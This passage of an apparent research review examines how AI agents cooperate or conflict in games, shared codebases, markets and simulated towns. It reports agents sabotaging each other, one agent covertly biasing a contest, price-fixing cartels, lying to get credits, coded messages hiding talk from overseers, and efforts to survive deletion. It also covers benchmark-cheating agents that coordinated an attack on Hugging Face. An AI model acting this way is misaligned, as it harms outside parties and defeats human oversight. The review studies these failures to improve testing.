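The standard models, in the upper part of the table, contributed more than the reasoning models below them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning harms cooperation. However, o3-mini contributed more as it spent more effort on reasoning. It also earned less, probably because punishment became more common relative to rewards. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. At high effort, agents ended up with less than if everyone had free-ridden. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run.

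People in the earlier study punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Given this difference, the fact that Llama contributed as much on average as people did is weak evidence that it would respond to a free rider as they do.

### Newer models and better reasons to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a game in which two sellers can undercut each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3 model nearly always defected when they played once. Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning on or off, and the Qwen model was not a reasoning model, so defection was not limited to reasoning models. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated in about half of its decisions, though much less often in the public goods game.

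The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, so models that defected were following instructions. The more informative results come from games in which the researchers added incentives to cooperate. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, or sign a contract with payments attached. In theory, self-interested players can sustain full cooperation under each of these arrangements.

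The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | Average | After selection for earnings |
|---|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own record | 0.32 | – |
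| New partners, with their record and their partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection eliminated the little cooperation in the plain games but made cooperation almost universal under the arrangements tested. Reputation helped least, and it worked slightly worse when agents saw more of the past. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. In theory, all the arrangements can produce the same result, so a developer could not have predicted these differences from the theory.

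*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found reasoning models that cooperate under the right conditions. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with partners that tried to exploit them. All three cooperated every time in a harmony game, where each player also does best by cooperating. Non-reasoning models did not always cooperate in that game, so their cooperation in other games may partly come from misunderstanding the payoffs. The harmony game was run only once per model in each condition.

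Together, these studies suggest that recent models follow the incentives described to them more closely than 2024 models did. This makes them worse partners in a public goods game played once, and often good partners when cooperating benefits them. But following incentives doesn't reliably lead them to the better outcome. In a Stag Hunt, where players need only trust each other to reach it, GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

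### The same model under different instructions

GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's public goods games but free-rode in about 80 percent of Tewolde and colleagues' games. A contribution returned half its value to the giver in both studies (Tewolde and colleagues multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them among three players), so the payoffs can hardly explain the difference. But Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points and had it reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning had also reduced its cooperation in Li and Shirado's experiment. Group size and the exact wording also differed, so the comparison does not isolate one cause.

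The story used to present a problem can also affect how well models do. In GovSim, they did better in the fishing version than in the versions about sheep or pollution, although all three are mathematically the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because agents have to track only one quantity. Language models may also have learned more about overfishing than about the other two problems.

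Some results are less sensitive. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retested Llama 3.3 and o1-mini with different payoffs and with instructions written as a story, and Llama largely kept cooperating while o1-mini kept defecting. They retested only these two models, which had the highest and lowest contributions in the original experiment. Models nearer the middle might change more easily, so a tester would need to try several wordings on each before treating its score as a property of the model.

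## Language-model agents that share computers, markets and simulated towns

In GovSim, an agent could only choose a catch and talk about it. In 2026, researchers also tested agents with real tools. Over hours or days, these agents ran programs, changed shared files, set prices or moved around a simulated town. AI Village gives each agent its own computer and gives the whole group a shared goal and a chat. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Agents with real tools can help or harm one another in ways the designers never listed, and they can also affect people outside the test.

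### Three agents and one program

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests of this kind that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran on its own models. In the main experiment, Anthropic instructed three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

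Only one language can win, but if the agents keep overwriting one another's work, the program may never run properly in any language. The situation is therefore mixed-motive. It resembles Chicken, although Anthropic assigned no payoffs, because each agent wants the others to give way and all of them lose if none does.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, when in fact each was only following its instructions. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage grew more aggressive over time. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

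- **Force**: one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity**: all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce**: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled**: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful episodes, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they kept failing to consider the other agents' goals.

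The 98 percent figure reflects only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic would have counted these episodes as force if it had stopped them earlier. It warns that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

A truce may not give users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to let this show. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. This was a truce by Anthropic's definition, even though the Rust agent had biased the contest.

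With 120 episodes per model, chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between models. But every episode posed the same kind of conflict, and every agent faced copies of itself, as in self-play. A truce may be easier to reach with a partner that reasons the same way.

### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of one model tend to act alike when they have similar instructions and information. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time chose the same name for a new branch of their shared code. In another, the agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

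This similarity can lead all the agents to make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5 percent chance of making a certain error. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more of them make it is about 1 in 16,000. If the agents are exact copies in the same situation, all ten make it 5 percent of the time. Both groups average half an error per task, so researchers who report only averages would miss the difference.

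Anthropic saw something similar when agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests make sense for one agent but block the system when every agent makes them, much as unrestrained picking ruins an orchard in Commons Harvest. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

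In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Players that always choose the same move as each other can't exploit one another, so these agents would have earned more by continuing to cooperate.

Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

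### Working together, or just keeping apart

Agents that act alike can still work together poorly. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

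A tester who counted only conflicts would have rated the agents that avoided one another as good cooperators. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Cooperation is easier when agents can divide a task into independent parts. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so using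 both would find more than using either alone.

### Whom to believe

Agents that cooperate by talking also have to judge what the others tell them. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent.

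A second test required agents to trust information that only one of them had. Suppose four agents compare two job candidates. All four know the same two good things about candidate A, and each also knows a different good thing about candidate B. B is stronger on the combined evidence, four points to two, but the group will choose A if the agents discuss only what they all know. In Anthropic's version, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent. The other models did worse than a coin toss because the shared evidence favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

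Anthropic points out that these failures are in one respect opposites, so making an agent more sceptical in general would reduce one and increase the other. But a model can do well on both tests, as Mythos 5 did.

### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that they all obtained at the same cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, in which keeping the price high counts as cooperation and undercutting counts as defection. In an invented example, three sellers pay 10 for an item and 30 customers each buy one from the cheapest seller. If all three charge 15, each sells ten items and earns 50. A seller that cuts its price to 14 takes all 30 customers and earns 120. But if the others also cut their prices, the price falls towards 10 and the profits disappear.

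When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list, which Anthropic also calls collusion. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition. Anthropic does not report how far prices stayed above cost, which would help distinguish collusion from competition.

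Anderson describes a related case in Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation in which agents compete. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either.

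### Emergence World

Anthropic's experiments lasted hours, but in *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran agents in simulated towns for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds agents for businesses. They created five towns of ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

Each town had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents could propose and vote on new rules. Agents had long-term memories, roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools. They had to earn energy to survive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

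The table combines the paper's results with crime counts from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and arsons. The table includes only deceptions that the researchers could confirm from the simulation's records.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
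| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when records showed that it still had credits. The count excludes 11 other cases that were part of experiments the agents had declared. How well-behaved this town appears therefore depends on whether a researcher measures crime or deception.

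The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime because its agents did very little. They failed to take the actions needed to survive, so their peacefulness is no more evidence of restraint than that of the small-network agents in Gathering.

Asking another language model to find deceptions was not enough to confirm them. In the mixed town, a model flagged 28 statements as deceptive, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12 against records. Seven were not deceptions, and the other nine could not be checked. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of another agent's theft or arson.

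### Did bad company change the agents?

Emergence AI's most striking claim is that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, learned coercion and theft in the mixed town. The company calls this normative drift and concludes that safety depends on the whole group of agents and not just on the model. But the two Claude agents in that town committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. (The company's announcement gives the total as 352.)

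The Grok agents changed much more. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. Violence in the Grok town may also have provoked more violence, or agents may behave differently when they are about to run out of energy. Only three Grok agents lived in the mixed town, so their particular roles may have mattered too.

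Crime in the mixed town also levelled off, which the paper suggests may reflect restraint among the agents. The deaths of agents are a simpler explanation, since the company's announcement says crime levelled off when seven had died. One of the two Gemini agents responsible for most of the crimes had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Several other features of the study limit what the counts can show:

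- **Runs.** The researchers ran each town several times and say that the general pattern was the same, but their figures come from one run per town. Ten agents that influence one another for 15 days are closer to one observation than to ten.
- **Models.** They used cheaper models, not each company's best.
- **Instructions and tools.** An agent can commit arson only because the designers supplied a tool for it. Different warnings, another way to earn energy or a different set of tools could change the counts.
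- **Interests.** Emergence AI was reporting on its own platform. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* quotes its chief executive, who used the results to argue for safety systems based on mathematical proof. The company has released its prompts and logs, which should help others check the results.

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that the study does not rank the models.

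### The September sequel

Emergence World 2 ran for 16 days with newer models and added staged shocks, such as phishing and misinformation. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

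Barkley counts seven towns, but there were eight according to a Ukrainian report, 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, seven with a single model and one with a mix. According to the same report, malicious instructions in the phishing test misled a group of ten agents, which leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents. The episode ended with the burning of the simulated central bank.

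The sequel is best known for finding that many of the agents' messages became hard for people to understand over time. This happened to 55 percent of messages from Gemini agents, 50 percent from OpenAI agents, over 40 percent from Claude agents and about 20 percent from DeepSeek agents. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained understandable. The percentages combine different kinds of unclear writing. According to a Bulgarian report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, GPT-5.5 agents shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while Gemini agents became wordy and full of jargon.

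Groups that work together for long often use shorthand, so obscure messages alone do not show that agents were hiding something. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* describes better evidence of concealment. After a ban on contacting outsiders, Claude agents stopped using the word "contact" and continued in coded messages.

In the sequel, Grok's town collapsed on the fourth day. Grok's town in the first study had also lasted only about four days. According to the Bulgarian report, the agents in the sequel ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The repeated collapse is suggestive, but the sequel changed the models and the events, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether newer models behave better or worse.

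### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing harmed a real company. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, because they expected it to reject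 answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

The agents organised themselves well. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, though they still had some disputes.

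Some agents gave up their own tasks to run experiments that could end their run or make their task impossible, so that the others could learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for candidates and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. Many of the sacrifices may have been small, however. Recruiters sought agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating.

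The sociologist Or Rubin, whose analysis appears in i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), offers three possible explanations for the sacrifices. Training to be agreeable may make models give in to pressure, models may imitate the many examples of solidarity in human writing, or training in groups may have rewarded them for shared success. The incident is not enough to tell which is correct. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others, which fits the third explanation.

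Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. This rate may not hold for agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

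METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, worked within a scope that OpenAI set, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long records. They had no comparison group of similar agents without a message board, so they could not measure how much being in a group changed each agent's behaviour.

### Counting the harm to outsiders

The agents that attacked Hugging Face would look like excellent cooperators by the measures used in the earlier games, because they shared information, divided the work and took risks for the group's benefit. The sellers in the pricing game also solved their social dilemma, but at their customers' expense. A test of cooperation therefore also has to measure what happens to people outside the group.

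Melting Pot measured the returns of background players, but the customers in a market and the owners of a hacked server are not players, so testers have to represent them in the environment and record their losses separately. In the invented market, raising the price from 10 to 15 gives the sellers 150 more and costs the customers 150. The combined total would hide the customers' loss because it would not change, and the sellers' return alone would make collusion look like a success.

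Making agents less cooperative to prevent collusion could bring back the sabotage seen in the conflict over the shared program. Anderson expects developers to find it difficult to avoid both conflict and collusion, and criticises the safety reports companies publish with new models for including very few tests with several agents. Testing the same model for both dangers would show whether reducing one increases the other. Anthropic gives outcomes by model for the programming conflict but not for the pricing game, so its results cannot show whether the models that make peace most often are also the quickest to fix prices. Mythos 5, which reached a truce in 98 percent of episodes, gives some reason for concern. Anderson reports that copies of it used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on cybersecurity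 tasks.

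## Whether results carry over from one environment to the next

Staged testing works only if an agent's behaviour in one environment is evidence about its behaviour in the next. One way to check this is to follow a single method for producing cooperation from the smallest game to larger ones. Opponent shaping is a good candidate because researchers have tried it on payoff tables, on maps with moving players and on a language model.

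### Opponent shaping in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent that uses opponent shaping, unlike an independent learner, takes into account that its partner is also learning and that its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced one such method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They tested it in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the two suspects' payoffs (R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0). Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

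Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' long-run rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁ as things stand. A LOLA agent raises the reward it expects after its partner's next learning step. For small steps, its rule is

change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

where δ is the agent's own step size and η is its partner's. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent gains when its partner's policy shifts, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how far the agent can redirect that shift by changing its own policy.

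A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability r after its partner has cooperated, and otherwise defects. With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. At a discount factor of 0.96, the average rewards per round are

V₁ = −2 + 2q − 0.96rq and V₂ = −2 − q + 1.92rq

A naive agent lowers r because returning favours reduces its payoff by 0.96rq. But its partner gains by cooperating more whenever r is above 0.52, so an agent can teach its partner to cooperate by raising r. At q = r = 0.5, the bracket in the LOLA rule is −0.48 + η × 1.52 × 1.92, which is positive once η exceeds about 0.16. A LOLA agent then learns to return favours out of self-interest, provided it expects its partner to learn fast enough.

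In 50 training runs with the full policies, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. They averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues also mixed the types, with these results:

| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
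| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and an agent that expects a LOLA partner | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent that switches from naive learning to LOLA gets a higher reward whether its partner is a naive learner or a LOLA agent, and the partner's reward rises too. Looking one level further ahead does not increase an agent's reward against a LOLA partner.

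### Why LOLA is hard to run in larger games

Foerster and colleagues then tried LOLA in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60 percent when the agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

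When the agents lost direct access to each other's parameters, the share of coins going to the right player fell from 80 to 60 percent, but the gain in joint score per coin fell by two thirds. If that share is p, each coin adds an average of 1 − 2(1 − p) points to the joint score, which is 0.6 points at 80 percent and 0.2 at 60 percent.

The second term in the rule also becomes harder to estimate as policies grow. Two policies of five numbers each have 25 cross-derivatives, while two networks of 10,000 weights each have 100 million. Software doesn't have to write them all out, but it must still estimate their combined effect from episodes that depend heavily on chance. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that its partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption makes the method inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each is wrong about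 how the other learns.

### From exploitation to cooperation, and back

Later methods drop the formula and let the agent learn by trial and error how to influence its partner. The agent plays a series of episodes with a partner that learns after each one, and updates its own network only after the whole series. Its reward is the total over the series, so it benefits from early behaviour that teaches the partner something useful for later. An early method, M-FOS, needed one policy for playing and another for shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) combined them in a single network, Shaper, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

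Shaper was trained with naive learners in five games. Two are purely competitive, and the table covers the other three. In the largest of the three, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, two players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on a map, and the mix each player has collected determines how likely that player is to cooperate when they meet.

| Game | Shaper | Its naive partner | Two naive learners |
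|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, per round | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 each |
| Coin Game, per episode | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, per episode | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |

In the plain repeated game, Shaper came close to the best result an exploiter can get, which is 0 for itself and −3 for its partner. On the map, both players earned about four times as much as two naive learners did. A tester who had seen only the plain game would have expected the partner to do badly on the map too.

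Part of the reason is that an agent on the map can limit its partner's choices by picking up coins, which a payoff table does not allow. Early in a series, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, which left its partner little but "cooperate" coins. The partner was then rewarded for cooperating and learned to continue. This explains how the partner came to cooperate, but not why Shaper took so little advantage of it. M-FOS also exploited its partner in the plain game (−0.6 against −2.3), yet on the map it earned less than its partner (15.49 against 23.88).

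The Coin Game was a poor intermediate stage. A skilled agent could take all the coins before a beginner reached them, so the beginner learned nothing. Agents also didn't need memory to respond to a partner's past behaviour, because the positions of players and coins often revealed it. A shaper without memory scored 5.44, slightly more than Shaper. An agent can therefore do well in the game without the ability researchers wanted to test, even though the game looks harder than a payoff table.

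Khan and colleagues also ran a version of the plain game in which the partner stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper then switched to whatever earned the most reward against the partner's frozen policy, which meant exploiting the partner if that policy was cooperative. An agent that treats learning partners well may therefore exploit partners that no longer learn.

### Which partners make shaping cooperative

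Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied when shaping leads to cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their shaping agents learned to extort naive learners, pushing them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two of these extortionists met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated fully. Groups that mixed naive and shaping agents also reached cooperation, while groups of only shaping agents stayed stuck in mutual defection.

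The same analysis showed that two LOLA agents cooperate when they look ahead a few steps, but when they look ahead many steps, each tries to extort the other and both do badly. An apparent improvement in foresight therefore reverses the result within a single game.

Meulemans and colleagues' method needs neither second derivatives nor access to the partner's parameters. They applied it to a simplified two-player version of Clean Up, where it produced the same pattern as in the small game. Shaping agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. When paired with each other, shaping agents divided the work more fairly, attacked each other less and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods. The behaviour carried over from a payoff table to a map, though the evidence comes from five training runs of a two-player game, in which a free rider is easy to identify.

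Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, no longer needed separate naive learners. They trained agents that could adapt to a partner during a single 100-round game without any change to their networks. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They learned to work out whom they were facing and respond accordingly, which made them vulnerable to extortion, and mutual extortion again turned into cooperation.

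Either of two small changes to the training removed the cooperation. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that received information identifying each opponent. The second result is a problem for practical use, because agents in a market or an office will often know whom they are dealing with. The experiments cover only the Prisoner's Dilemma, though Weis and colleagues call their approach scalable because large language models already adapt to what they read.

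In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained agents built on a small Google language model with 2 billion parameters. One agent, the shaper, saw the last round and a running count of earlier outcomes, and answered with a single letter. It learned to exploit its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Chicken and in a purely competitive coin-matching game. In the Stag Hunt and a more cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it helped both players do better. Results were similar when the researchers made the games longer or shorter than in training.

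Across these studies, the ability to shape a partner's learning carried over well, even to a different kind of model. The effect on the partner varied with the game, whether the partner was also a shaper, and what the agent knew about the partner. Tests that measured only whether an agent can shape others would therefore show steady success without distinguishing agents that help their partners from agents that extort them.

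### When the rewards change

An environment can also change while its map, rules and players stay the same. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, a study from January, tested methods in which agents pay or penalise one another to make cooperation worthwhile. In one of these, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Cooperation is then the better choice if

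x ≥ P − S and x ≥ (T − R)/3

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is a third, so a token worth 1 is just enough. Multiplying all the payoffs by five leaves the dilemma the same, but the token would have to be worth 5.

Altmann and colleagues tested this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and an orchard game with twelve. Over 4,000 rounds of training, they made the rewards rise steadily to five times their original size, shrink to about 2 percent of it, climb in steps starting from ten times the original, or swing repeatedly towards zero. They ran each combination 20 times.

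MATE did very well with constant rewards, but with changing rewards it sustained cooperation only in the orchard with steadily rising rewards, and it sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO, which learns how large the incentives should be, worked under every change in the four-player Coin Game, but its performance declined in the other games. The token condition does not explain all of MATE's failures, because a token worth 1 more than meets it when rewards shrink. Perhaps tokens worth far more than anything in the game outweighed the game's own rewards.

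The researchers' own method, DRIVE, ties the incentive to the difference between the players' rewards. Suppose a defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. The defector reports its reward, and the partner replies with the difference, −3. The defector adds this to its reward and the partner subtracts it, so the defector ends up with −3 and the partner with 0. If the payoffs are multiplied by five, the difference is too, so the two rewards are still swapped. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating under the first three kinds of change, and under the fourth, cooperation recovered after brief dips.

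However, the method relies on honest reports. In Altmann and colleagues' own analysis, a defector that sends no report keeps its full gain. The tested changes also affected all players equally and kept the payoffs in the same order. Outside a test, a price change might increase only one party's temptation to defect.

### Goals that training did not separate

When training rewards an intended goal and an unintended one equally, the agent may learn either. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the unintended goal. This can happen even when the designers chose the right reward.

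*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

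Cooperative behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. The table lists some rival rules that could explain behaviour described earlier, with an environment that would distinguish them.

| Behaviour | Intended rule | Rival rule | Environment where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the last apples in a patch | Keep the resource alive | Avoid sparse patches | Dense patches are the fragile ones |
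| Cooperates with training partners | Cooperate with those who reciprocate | Cooperate with everyone | Some partners always defect |
| Reaches a truce with copies of itself | Settle conflicts fairly | Give way to agents that reason alike | The partner runs on another model |

Melting Pot's tests with strangers did this for the second row, when some prosocial agents kept cooperating with partners that gave nothing back. Anthropic's published truce results don't settle the third row.

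Testers therefore don't necessarily learn more from a more complex environment. If sparse patches are the fragile ones on every map, testers could use a hundred maps of increasing size and still not know whether the agent's rule depends on sparseness or fragility. They would learn more from one small map where dense patches are fragile. Testers can only distinguish between explanations they have thought of, so a good result rules out only some of the possible explanations.

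### The same payoffs in a different story

With language models, a change of wording can act like a change of environment. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, generated many short stories around a game with the same payoff structure. The models' choices varied considerably from story to story, but much of the variation was predictable from features of the story, so testers could measure which features matter instead of treating every story as a new problem. GovSim's fishing, sheep and pollution versions showed a similar effect.

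Famous games raise a further problem because a language model can recognise them and repeat the standard answer. Textbooks, articles and online discussions explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example. Recognition is hard to prove, because a model that recalls the answer makes the same choice as one that works it out. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tried to make memorised play less useful by varying the chance that a match would end after each round. Models from different companies still played differently. Google's, for instance, exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even in hostile groups. This suggests the models were not all using the same textbook strategy, but they could still have recognised the game.

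A more direct check would keep the familiar story and change the payoffs. Suppose each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent, two if only that prisoner stays silent, three if only that prisoner testifies, and four if both testify. Each then serves less time by staying silent, whatever the other does. A model that testifies anyway is probably responding to the story rather than the payoffs. Testers can also put the standard payoffs into an unfamiliar setting and rename the moves.

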